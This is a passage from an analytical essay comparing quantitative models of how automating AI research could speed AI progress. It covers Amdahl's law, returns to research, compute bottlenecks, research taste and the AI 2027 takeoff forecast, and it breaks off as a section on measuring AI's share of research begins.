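Multipliers this large seem to conflict with Amdahl's law, because any activity that AI doesn't speed up limits the pace of research. In an example from the critic quoted above, AI greatly speeds up 190 of 200 activities but is little help with the other ten, which take up 1 percent of the work. Research then cannot go more than 100 times as fast. For a multiplier of 2,000, the activities that AI cannot speed up would have to take less than 0.05 percent of the work, or just over a minute of a 40-hour week.

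Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI can also raise the value of each experiment. Suppose people spend half their time selecting experiments and half implementing them. If AI selects experiments instantly but doesn't speed up implementation, people can run twice as many experiments, by Amdahl's law. If AI's choices are also three times as valuable, research goes six times as fast.

They are right that the law limits only how fast a company can complete a given list of tasks, and that a company with better judgment would choose a different list. But the critic is right that better experiments cannot make up for every delay. AI research also includes collecting data, designing evaluations and managing training runs. A company that has to wait for people to produce training data may gain little from choosing its experiments well.

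In a comment on the critic's essay, Greenblatt argued that the milestone definitions remove much of the problem. The SAR is defined as doing the best human researcher's whole job 30 times as fast, so it leaves no important part of that job at human speed. In the critic's example, AI that did the last ten activities only as well as people but 30 times as fast would raise the limit from 100 to 3,000. Any remaining limit would have to come from something outside the researchers' work, such as compute.

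The critic accepted this in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI reached each milestone. But an AI with no weak spots should take longer to build than one that excels only at typical research tasks, so the critic now doubts that the human-only times are long enough. In the formula, doubling those times has the same effect as halving every multiplier. Greenblatt, by contrast, thinks the human-only times are somewhat too long and the multipliers too high. On balance, he expects a somewhat slower takeoff, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

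The definitions don't remove every bottleneck. Lifland would treat data collection separately from the work the milestones cover, although he and Kokotajlo expect synthetic data to reduce the need for it. The SC automates only coding, so the rest of the researchers' work limits the overall speedup, as Amdahl's law describes. The same critic argues in *When Decades Become Days* that even automating 80 percent of AI research would not make progress five times as fast, because it also depends on compute and data. With the exponent of 0.55 used earlier, a multiplier of 5 requires a 19-fold speedup in serial labor. If that came only from saving researchers' time, AI would have to do about 95 percent of their work.

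Engineers spend much of their time on work other than coding, so the SC's multiplier of 5 can't come from saved time alone and depends on the guesses about how much more a company could learn from its compute. At the other end of the forecast, the critic describes one way to reach the 2,500-fold speedup in the *AI 2027* scenario. AI would have to choose experiments 10 times as well, learn 5 times as much from each, avoid bugs that would have ruined half of them, and run each on a twenty-fifth of the compute. The critic considers any one of these a remarkable achievement.

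Some of what an ASI would need to know may also be hard to learn from experiments inside an AI company. The critic gives the example of Waymo, which rented a San Francisco parking lot for its self-driving cars, where they honked at one another through the night. Nobody had anticipated the problem, and it appeared only when the company operated many cars. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast, the step from SIAR to ASI takes about two months, which leaves AI little time to learn from such mistakes.

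## Converting faster research into faster AI progress

The same increase in research output can lead to a brief burst of AI progress or to a takeoff that keeps accelerating. The outcome depends on whether better AI adds enough research to make up for improvements getting harder to find. Experiment compute matters too, since a company with millions of AI researchers may not have enough chips to test their ideas.

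### A one-time increase in research

Suppose a company doubles its research input once and then holds it constant. Multiplying both sides of the growth equation, S′/S = R · S^(−β), by S^β and adding up the progress since the starting date, when S is 1, gives

S^β = 1 + β · (total research since the start)

After t years, total research is R·t with constant input and 2R·t if that input is doubled. Once enough time has passed for the 1 to be negligible, doubling the input doubles S^β and so multiplies software efficiency by 2^(1/β). That factor is 2 when β is 1, 4 when β is 0.5, and about 10 when β is 0.3.

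The table uses a β of 0.5 and an initial R of 1.61, the value for software that starts out growing fivefold a year.

| Years | Efficiency, original research input | Efficiency, doubled input | Ratio of efficiencies | Ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 18 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 25 | 82 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 82 | 292 | 3.6 | 1.06 |

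The growth rate approaches 1/(βt) in both cases. R does not appear in that expression, so doubling research has no effect on long-run growth.

The company with doubled research still reaches every level of efficiency in half the time, so an 82-fold improvement takes five years instead of ten. Dividing the years humans alone would need by a multiplier of 2 is therefore correct, but permanently doubling the yearly growth rate overstates progress by more each year.

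AI companies normally increase their research input over time. If research input R grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of software efficiency settles at that rate divided by β. With β at 0.5, software efficiency can keep growing fivefold a year only if research input grows about 2.2-fold a year. If research input doubles once and then resumes that growth, software eventually becomes four times as efficient as it would have been, and its growth returns to fivefold a year. Research input would have to grow fivefold a year for software efficiency to keep growing 25-fold a year.

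### When better AI pays for the next improvement

Once AI does the research, better software can provide the growing research input. Modelers measure the strength of this feedback with r, the number of times AI's research output doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If labor is the only research input and doubling labor doubles the research done, r equals 1/β.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If r is 2, each doubling of cumulative research raises AI's research output fourfold. The next doubling requires twice as much work, but takes half as long. If r is 1, output doubles and each doubling of cumulative research takes the same amount of time. If r is 0.5, output rises 1.4-fold and each doubling of cumulative research takes 1.4 times as long as the last.

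In the next table, the first doubling of software efficiency always takes three months. Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient.

| r | Time for the second doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8 months | 7 months |
| 2 | 2.1 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 2.7 months | 19 months |
| 1 | 3 months | 30 months |
| 0.83 | 3.5 months | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 6 months | about 250 years |

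These figures hold r constant. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect r to fall as AI approaches the limits of intelligence, which would slow the later doublings.

The *AI 2027* takeoff forecast implies an r of about 4. Total research grows from 10 years to 15, or about 0.6 of a doubling, between AI that matches the company's median researcher and the SAR. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the progress multiplier to rise about fivefold over the same period, or 2.3 doublings. Dividing 2.3 by 0.6 gives about 4. The five-year increase in total research is a guess with an 80 percent range of 1 to 25 years, which gives an r between 1.3 and 17.

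Davidson's best guess for r in 2022 was 2, and his later work with Thomas Houlden puts it at 1.2. Even the lower figure allows rapid progress. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Davidson gave a 50 percent chance that full automation of AI research would produce three years of normal progress in one year.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares a new estimate with several published ones, including two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill and one by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

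| Estimate | r | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Language models |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Computer vision |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Computer vision |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Mainly the falling cost of running language models |
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Computer chess |

Four of the five ranges include 1, so the data do not settle whether research on fixed hardware would accelerate or slow down. All five central estimates are well below 4.

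The estimates use different units, which makes the gap between them look smaller than it is. Kokotajlo and Lifland count doublings of the progress multiplier, which already accounts for limits on experiment compute. The other estimates count doublings of software efficiency, which determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can run. Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the progress multiplier, so converting the lower estimates into Kokotajlo and Lifland's units would widen the gap.

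### Old capabilities at lower cost, or new ones at the same cost

Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute most of the disagreement to how researchers measure software progress. Researchers usually measure how much less compute today's algorithms need to match an older AI. They could also measure how much more compute the older algorithms would need to match today's AI. If old algorithms benefit little from extra compute, the second figure could be far larger. In a hypothetical case, a 2025 algorithm might match a 2015 system with a thousandth of the compute, while the 2015 algorithm would need a million times more compute to match a 2025 system.

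Kokotajlo and Lifland compare this to Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, who would never play as well as the top chess programs even if he studied for billions of years. They think Davidson adjusts too little when he doubles his estimate of r to account for new capabilities at fixed compute.

They have good reason to think the usual method gives too low a figure, but they haven't measured the right one. Nobody can train a 2015 algorithm on a million times more compute to see how it would perform. If no amount of compute would let it match newer algorithms, the gain would be infinite, and a model based on effective compute could not use that figure.

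Some evidence suggests that the gains depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a language model, improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold a year for small ones. This supports the view that progress looks bigger when measured at the frontier.

If new algorithms show their full benefit only in larger training runs, a company with fixed compute would gain less from them, which is also a reason to doubt a software intelligence explosion. In an extreme version that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms stop helping once they need more training compute than the company has. They also point out that companies may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because their runs kept growing. A company with fixed compute would have reason to look for algorithms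 that work well in small runs.

### When people still do some of the research

If AI does all the research, an r above 1 is enough for progress to accelerate. Tadepalli instead assumes that the share of tasks automated approaches 100 percent without reaching it, and finds that a software intelligence explosion then requires that two returns both exceed 1.

The efficiency return is r applied to the tasks AI has already taken over, and it measures how quickly a fixed stock of chips can do more of that work. The capability return measures how quickly the labor multiplier would rise if AI labor were unlimited, so that only the remaining human tasks limited research. If efficiency improves fast enough but the share of automated tasks does not rise fast enough, the tasks people still do hold research back. In the opposite case, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labor over more tasks.

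Tadepalli estimates that the AI work a given amount of compute can do grows about 2.5-fold a year. Staff numbers at the leading companies grow about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first figure by that of the second gives the efficiency return of 1.07.

The capability return comes from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. Each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that people still had to do, based on how long people took to complete 96 of METR's test tasks. The resulting return is 3.45, with a 95 percent range from 0.60 to 8.22.

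Both returns exceed 1 in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the simulations only reflect the spread of published evidence. The efficiency return is the lower of the two in 80 percent of the simulations, and the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome. The capability return also depends on the assumption that METR's test tasks vary in length in the same way as work inside an AI company, although METR did not choose them as a sample of that work.

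The parameter ranges in Kwa's timelines model for METR rule out this kind of explosion. As the automated share of tasks approaches 100 percent, the human share shrinks in proportion to S^(−v), where v is the speed of automation, and the labor multiplier grows as S^v. Research production then grows as S^(α·v), so progress on fixed compute accelerates only if α times v exceeds β. Kwa allows α up to 0.35 and v up to 0.67, so their product is at most 0.23, below his minimum of 0.3 for β. His model can still reach 99 percent automation in the early 2030s because compute and human labor keep growing.

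Tadepalli and Kwa disagree mainly about why software has improved so fast. Tadepalli credits the growth in staff and leaves experiment compute out of the model. Kwa gives compute between 65 and 88 percent of the combined weight of labor and compute, so extra labor speeds up progress much less.

### Experiment compute as a second input

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90 percent of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and 10 percent on the final training runs of its products. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists limited experiment compute and limited training data as two reasons software progress might slow even with a very large AI workforce.

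Historical estimates of r can hide this limit. Companies added both researchers and chips in the years the data cover, but in a software intelligence explosion only research labor grows. Under a Cobb-Douglas function, multiplying r by labor's share of the exponents corrects for this, provided that labor and compute grew at about the same rate. With the labor share of 0.55 used earlier, an r of 2 falls to 1.1, an r of 1.2 to 0.66, and Tadepalli's 1.07 to about 0.6. Progress still accelerates slightly in the first case but slows down in the other two. The correction does not apply to the *AI 2027* figure of 4.

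The other question is whether labor can make up for missing compute at all. Kwa uses a Cobb-Douglas function, in which ρ is zero. The AI Futures Model has a median ρ of about −0.15 for labor and compute. The table shows how much more labor raises research production when compute is fixed, under the simplifying assumption that the two inputs have equal weight.

| Increase in research labor | Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) | Slight complements (ρ = −0.15) | Fixed proportions |
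|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.9 | 1 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.8 | 1 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 13 | 1 |
| 1 million times | 1,000 | 46 | 1 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 102 | 1 |

Kwa defends the Cobb-Douglas function even though it lets unlimited compute produce unlimited progress. He thinks infinite compute would let people reach superintelligence in days or weeks, and that it might then produce algorithms in months that would otherwise take humans billions of years. He adds that the ratio of labor to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold during the period he models, so the choice of function has little effect on his results.

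The second argument is stronger, and the table supports it, since increasing labor tenfold gives nearly the same result under both functions. But Kwa's model stops before superintelligence, and his first argument concerns unlimited compute. A software intelligence explosion involves very large amounts of labor on fixed compute, where the functions differ by a factor of 20 or more.

Even with a ceiling on research production, software could still improve greatly. If research production rose 100-fold and stayed there, software would eventually be 100^(1/β) times as efficient as it would have been without the increase, or 10,000 times if β is 0.5. The ceiling also does not limit gains from better research taste, which the AI Futures Model treats separately.

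*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, provides the best direct evidence on how well labor can replace compute. In the baseline model mentioned earlier, labor and compute are strong substitutes, while in the other model their elasticity of substitution is about zero, so they must be used in fixed proportions. The same companies' data therefore imply, depending on the model, that AI labor could speed up research on a fixed supply of chips almost without limit or not at all.

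Whitfill and Wu had to build their measures of research compute and wages from limited data, and they plan randomized experiments to get a better estimate. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Until there is better evidence, a forecast of a very fast takeoff on fixed hardware should give results for several values of ρ.

### Measuring the strength of the whole loop

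Cunningham and colleagues combine these effects without specifying the full research function. They use elasticities, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent. Better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI speeds up the search for better software. Multiplying the elasticities of these steps gives the strength of that loop. Existing software also affects how hard the next improvement is to find, which forms a second loop. If the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1, progress accelerates even without more staff or computing power.

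They rearrange this condition so that a single product has to exceed 1:

(return to research) × (research gained from better AI) × (capability gained from better software)

The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. It resembles r, but the input includes compute for experiments and for running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

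| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | 1 | Software efficiency and research input both triple each year |
| Capability gained from better software | 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency | Scores of models trained with different amounts of compute |
| Research gained per ECI point, needed | 15% | Calculated from the two values above |
| Research gained per ECI point, observed | About 9% | Fourfold productivity gain over 16 ECI points |

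With these values, doubling software efficiency raises AI capability by about 4.5 ECI points. Each point raises research input by 9 percent, which compounds to nearly 50 percent. Research input would have to double to produce the next doubling of efficiency, so the loop, with a strength of about 0.56, is not yet self-sustaining.

The observed 9 percent is the least reliable figure. It is based on the assumption that AI gave engineers no speedup in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold speedup by the time of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 ECI points higher. The fourfold figure comes from Anthropic employees' own estimates for another model, Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. They acknowledge that making people more productive raises total research by less, because research also needs compute. With a labor exponent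 of 0.55, a fourfold gain in labor raises research only 2.1-fold, or about 5 percent per ECI point.

An error in the return to research could have the opposite effect. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate that it grows tenfold. If research input still triples, the return rises to 2.1 and the strength of the loop to about 1.2, which is enough for acceleration. Correcting the productivity figure as well brings the strength back down to about 0.65. Their conclusion is probably right for the period since early 2025, but it depends on poorly measured numbers.

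The figure is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests AI has become much more useful, but it also means research input may be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would lower the return to research.

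In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors, Cunningham and Whitfill, call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They think the most uncertain link is the effect of better AI on the pace of software progress, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A feedback loop that exceeds 1 may not stay above 1. Suppose training a model has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage 100 times as efficient nearly doubles overall efficiency, and further improvements to it add almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary spurts of growth because AI will probably be better at improving some parts of training than others.

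Fast progress is also poor evidence that the loop is self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models the delay between an improvement and its use in the next AI system. In the basic version of the model, more staff or compute speeds up progress without changing whether improvements amplify one another. The delay also limits how fast they can do so. If each improvement leads to 1.5 times as much further improvement and a new system takes six months, the effect can grow at most 2.25-fold a year, however much research the company does. The scenarios use illustrative parameters, so they don't show how strong the loop is today.

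### Feedback through other industries

The calculation above holds the supply of chips fixed. But better AI also helps people design chips, and it earns money that companies can spend on more compute and research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes these effects in a model that takes task shares as inputs and in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. When AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that growth in the equations becomes infinite. Infinite growth is impossible in reality, so the result shows only that growth would become extremely fast before some limit outside the model stopped it.

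The result depends on several feedback loops reinforcing one another. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition under which two linked kinds of research accelerate. Suppose the feedback loop within software research has a strength of 0.9 and the one within hardware research has a strength of 0.6. Neither field accelerates alone, because the strengths fall short of 1 by 0.1 and 0.4. Together they accelerate if the product of their effects on each other exceeds the product of those shortfalls, which is 0.04. If a 1 percent improvement in either field speeds up progress in the other by 0.25 percent, the product of the effects is 0.0625, so both fields accelerate. A small amount of automation outside software can therefore matter a lot when the strength of the software loop is already close to 1.

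Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. Tadepalli similarly finds that the share of tasks automated has to rise fast enough.

The simulation begins with software research fully automated, so no human tasks remain to slow it. The simulation therefore does not predict when full automation will happen, and it is compatible with the finding that the loop is too weak today, when people still do much of the work. It also describes a different kind of takeoff from the one in *AI 2027*, whose progress multiplier covers only software. A modeler using that multiplier has to add the growth of chips and investment separately.

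## Representing AI that outperforms researchers at every task

The share of tasks automated can't exceed 100 percent, but AI can keep getting faster, cheaper and better after it reaches that point. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes full automation as AI that can substitute for any remote research and development worker at a leading AI company. Two companies could both have such AI, and one could still do many times as much research as the other.

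Suppose three companies have each automated 100 percent of their research tasks, so their research labor is the size of their AI workforce. The first runs 10 research labor equivalents for each researcher it used to employ, and the second runs 10,000. With the exponent of 0.275 used earlier to convert parallel labor into software progress, their progress multipliers are 1.9 and 12.6. The third also runs 10 equivalents per former researcher, but its AI chooses experiments that are four times as valuable, so its multiplier is about 7.5. Amdahl's law gives all three infinite research labor because their task share is 100 percent.

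A model based on the task share therefore needs some other quantity that can keep growing, and modelers have chosen different ones.

### More AI workers

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model represents AI that outperforms researchers at every task through the size of the AI workforce. After full automation, the workforce keeps growing because companies acquire more compute and better software lets each chip run more copies. This growth could be fast. In Kwa's timelines model for METR, effective compute grows 13-fold a year at first, and the potential AI workforce grows at the same rate because Kwa assumes that running AI becomes more efficient as quickly as training it does. The workforce growth has no effect in his model, because human labor always limits the research. In a fully automated company, it would double the progress multiplier every year.

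Kokotajlo and Lifland project that the leading company in *AI 2027* will have computing power equal to 10 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2027. With 5 percent of it, the company could initially run 200,000 copies of an automated researcher. Together they would do the work of 50,000 top researchers working at 30 times human speed, or 1.5 million working at human speed.

So many researchers might not find enough useful work to do. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that a factory with twice the inputs can at least make everything twice, whereas a second copy of the same research paper is worth almost nothing. In his model, the ceiling on useful parallel work described earlier rises as the tools for coordinating researchers improve. If it rises as fast as the workforce grows, the usual predictions hold.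 If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, an explosion comes more slowly. If it rises only fast enough for steady growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with everything the others know. But the copies share the same biases. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. At some point, which is still unknown for AI research, additional agents mostly duplicate one another's work. He proposes looking for that point by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed period.

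Davidson's model also leaves out any advantage AI might have over the best people, apart from greater numbers and lower cost. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, he did not design the main model to predict what happens after AI research is fully automated. In a separate part of his report, he estimates a 65 percent chance that software progress would then accelerate by itself, with a median rise in effective compute of 100- to 1,000-fold if it did.

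### Better work counted as more workers

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden count improvements in AI quality as extra workers. They start with how much less compute AI needs to match earlier performance, which determines how many more copies a company can run. They then raise the estimate to allow for better performance with the same compute, and express the total as a gain in parallel workers. If new software halved the compute needed to run a copy, and each new copy were worth four old ones, the workforce would count as eight times as large.

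Counting a better worker as several extra workers keeps everything in one unit, so a modeler can use historical data on efficiency and the estimates of r based on it. But it is hard to decide how many extra workers a better one is worth. If AI chooses experiments that are twice as valuable, the progress multiplier doubles. With the exponent of 0.275, doubling it by hiring would take about 12 times as many workers. That exponent is based on the assumption that parallel labor converts to serial labor with an exponent of 0.5. The same improvement would be worth only 6 times as many workers if the right value were 0.7, and 67 times as many if it were 0.3.

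One reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* complained that the estimate of diminishing returns to parallel labor had no justification, and that half the inputs to another important estimate were guesses by five employees of AI companies. The reader worried that people would mistake the model's formality for evidence. The first complaint is serious here because converting better researchers into a larger number of average ones magnifies any error in the estimate of those returns. If Trammell is right that extra workers eventually add nothing, the conversion fails, since no number of average researchers could match a better one.

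### A curve that aims above 100 percent, or never gets there

The AI Futures Model uses an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can perform. By default the curve levels off at 105 percent, but the model caps the share at 100 percent. The extra 5 points only make the curve reach 100 percent at a finite level of capability, instead of approaching it without ever getting there.

The exact height at which the curve levels off matters more than one might expect. The table shows how much more effective compute is needed to raise the share from 50 to 100 percent, and how long that takes if effective compute grows 13-fold a year. It uses a slope within Kwa's range. With that slope, a curve that levels off at 100 percent would rise from 50 to 73 percent when effective compute grows 12-fold.

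| Curve levels off at | Growth in effective compute, from 50% to 100% of tasks | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Never reaches 100% | Never |
| 101% | about 100,000-fold | 4.5 years |
| 105% | about 2,300-fold | 3 years |
| 110% | about 500-fold | 2.4 years |

Kwa calls the default of 105 percent "somewhat arbitrary", and there is no measurement that supports choosing it over 101 or 110. If the modeler sets the capability needed for the Automated Coder separately, from METR's time horizon or from revenue, this value affects only the path to that capability. But the AI Futures Project now prefers to extrapolate from today's coding uplift and its growth rate, in which case the value should also affect the predicted date.

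The curve determines when AI can do all the coding, but not how good the AI is. In the model, AI keeps getting more efficient at each coding task after that point, much as Davidson's workforce keeps growing. Each further gain speeds up research less because experiments need compute. The total possible speedup is very uncertain. The developers' 90 percent range for the pace of research with unlimited coding labor is 2 to 201 times the normal pace.

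Kwa takes the opposite approach and never allows full automation. Better AI speeds up research only by shrinking the share of the work that people still do. He stops his simulations at 99.9999 percent automation, where research labor is a million times as large and the tasks left to people would once have taken a seventh of a second of a 40-hour week. At that point the human share only keeps the equation finite and no longer plausibly describes anyone's job.

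Even under this conservative assumption, most of Kwa's simulations have research output rising between 300- and 3,000-fold by 2035, partly because compute keeps growing. His model cannot represent AI that gets much more out of each experiment than any person could. He regards the early stages of research taste as continuous with the planning that coding involves, and ignores the later stages. He warns that takeoff could be faster than his model predicts if superhuman taste makes AI development far more efficient.

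### Research taste as a separate skill

The AI Futures Model directly includes the possibility of AI that outperforms researchers at every task. It multiplies research taste (how much the company learns from each experiment) by the amount of experimentation, which depends on coding labor and compute.

The model bases its taste scale on differences among people. The median researcher at an AI company has a taste of 1, and in the December 2025 version a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, has a taste of 3.7. Each standard deviation thus multiplies taste by about 1.5. The model extends the scale beyond the human range until taste approaches an assumed limit, so an AI twice as far above the median as that researcher would have a taste of nearly 14. A survey of 12 people suggested that a standard deviation is worth about as much near the top of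 the human range as in the middle, but it could not show whether the pattern continues beyond the best people.

AI's research taste improves by a constant number of standard deviations for each doubling of effective compute. The developers estimated this rate from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on various other measures. AI replaces the researchers whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average across the resulting team. AI as good as the median researcher raises that average by only about 12 percent, because it replaces only the weaker half. AI as good as the top researcher raises it 3.4-fold, and any further improvement in the AI's taste raises the company's taste by the same amount.

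Taste can make progress accelerate on its own if it improves faster than research gets harder. Let m be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. If compute and coding labor stay constant, taste grows in proportion to S^m, and the growth equation becomes

S′/S = constant · S^(m−β)

Progress speeds up if m is greater than β. Each doubling of taste then takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before, a factor less than 1.

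In December 2025, the median values were 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β. At those values, software efficiency had to rise about 16-fold for taste to double. By then each experiment was twice as useful, but a given percentage improvement took 2.4 times as much research, so the next doubling of taste took 20 percent longer than the last. Taste alone was therefore not quite enough to accelerate progress at the median. It was enough in 38 percent of the simulations, and in 17 percent each doubling took at most 0.7 times as long as the last, roughly the pace in the older *AI 2027* forecast. The other simulations could still produce a fast takeoff, because compute grows in the full model and coding continues to improve.

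A result this close to the threshold is sensitive to small changes in the model's parameters, and the AI Futures Project revised some of its estimates in August 2026. Lifland raised his median for the rate at which AI taste improves (its "slope" in the model) from 2.1 to 2.3, and his median for the taste of a top researcher from 3.7 to 4. Halstead chose higher values for both, while Kokotajlo kept his earlier estimates. The last column below is a rough calculation that assumes the December result used Lifland's old values and changes only those values, leaving β and everything else the same.

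| Estimate | Slope | Top researcher's taste | Time for each doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before the update | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.21 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 1.07 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 | 0.89 |

On these figures, Lifland's median still implies that taste-driven progress slows down, while the other two medians imply that it accelerates. The three disagree even though they work on the same model and differ only modestly about two inputs.

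Lifland's and Halstead's new values rely partly on an evaluation of research taste by P-Zero Research, which the AI Futures Project described as forthcoming. In preliminary results, Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model released in July 2026, matched "expert humans" on tasks with verifiable answers. If that carries over to real research, AI may already have good research taste by the time it automates coding, which would shorten the step from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher. But outsiders could not check the evaluation when Lifland and Halstead changed their values. A company's most important research decisions also often have no quickly verifiable answer, so they may differ from the tasks in the evaluation.

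Tests of those decisions have a different problem. Anthropic describes a benchmark, TASTE, in which models compare proposals for AI safety research. Because there is no correct answer to check, it scores models by how often they agree with experienced researchers. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the AI had few words to reason with and no web search. Even if both had more time, a test that rewards agreement with people can't show that AI has better taste than they do, which the upper part of the model's scale requires.

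*TastyBench* avoids this by asking models to predict how quickly papers will accumulate citations, so in principle AI could beat the experts. But papers also gain citations because their topics are fashionable or their authors are famous, so a high score wouldn't necessarily mean that AI could choose better experiments.

A deeper disagreement is whether the limit set by compute also applies to gains from research taste. In the earlier illustration from Forethought, unlimited labor speeds up software progress only about 30-fold on fixed compute, and that labor includes better judgment. The AI Futures Model instead multiplies by taste after applying the limit, so a 3.7-fold gain in taste would raise the same ceiling to about 110-fold.

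A better choice of experiment yields more from the same chips, which is a good argument for the AI Futures Model's treatment. But researchers develop taste by seeing how experiments turn out, and what they learn becomes less useful as the field moves on. If AI needs many experiments to keep its judgment current, fixed compute would limit taste too, and m would fall as software improved. The condition for acceleration assumes this doesn't happen.

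### Multipliers without a ceiling

A progress multiplier can represent AI that surpasses people because it can always go higher, but its definition doesn't determine where it should stop. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the multiplier reaches 1,000,000 by 2035. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that it has to level off somewhere, but say they put little effort into estimating where because the story would be much the same if it stopped at 1,000.

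The formula for the time between milestones supports them on that point. A hand calculation with their median inputs gave a takeoff of about ten months. Capping the multiplier at 250 lengthens this to only about 13 months, but a cap of 30 lengthens it to more than four years, because the later milestones require many years of human work. Forethought's ceiling for unlimited labor on fixed compute is roughly 30, so the *AI 2027* forecast depends on better judgment pushing the multiplier well past that.

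Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a high plateau partly because human research skill seems to spread out toward the top. In their small survey, the median researcher at a leading company had about a third of the research taste of the best one. They guess that this median researcher is 3 to 10 times as good as the median AI researcher in the world, and that the average person could hardly do the work.

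They then draw an analogy with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a long time will probably last about as long again. Similarly, the best research skill a human could possibly have might be as far above today's top researchers as they are above their more ordinary colleagues. They suggest that with a thousand or a million Earths, somebody would have about 10 times the taste of today's best researchers. AI could go further, because its designers can change its size, architecture and learning algorithm. They compare their uncertainty about how much further to that of a caveman who wades into the sea and wonders how deep it gets miles from shore.

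They call this reasoning "highly speculative", and the spread in their later model suggests a smaller number. If today's best researcher is one in a thousand, a pool a thousand times larger would include someone who is one in a million. In the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model, that person's taste would be only about twice as good as the best today, and a pool a million times larger would raise this to about 3.4 times. The argument from human variation therefore supports some improvement over the best people, but much less than a factor of 10. Most of the remaining rise in the multiplier has to come from AI being a different kind of mind, for which there is no comparable data.

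Very high multipliers also lack a clear meaning, because AI may eventually make discoveries that people would never make, just as people have made discoveries that chimpanzees never would. The multiplier for such discoveries would be infinite. Kokotajlo and Lifland have no firm solution to this, but they suggest reading 1,000,000 as a sort of average across fields, where some have a multiplier of 1,000, some a much higher one and some an infinite one.

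An ordinary average can't give a finite progress multiplier if AI makes a discovery that people never would. Suppose AI makes 100 discoveries in 100 days, one a day. People would need 1,000 days for each of the first 99 and would never make the last. The multiplier is 1,000 for the first 99 and infinite for all 100. To get a multiplier of 1,000,000 for all 100, a modeler would have to assume that people could make the last discovery in about 270,000 years. That figure is arbitrary, and a different one would give a different multiplier.

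Leaving out discoveries that people could never make keeps the ratio of human to AI research time finite, but it measures only how much faster AI does research that people could also do. For the discoveries left out, a modeler has to estimate directly how many experiments the AI would need and how long they would take to run, rather than start from human research time.

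## Measuring the share of AI research that AI performs

A forecast based on the task share needs today's value of f. In the conversion formulas, f is the share of researchers' pre-AI hours that AI saves on the same work, minus the time people spend checking and correcting AI. Several published percentages resemble f but measure lines of code, tasks that AI leads, or tasks it can finish.

### Lines of code

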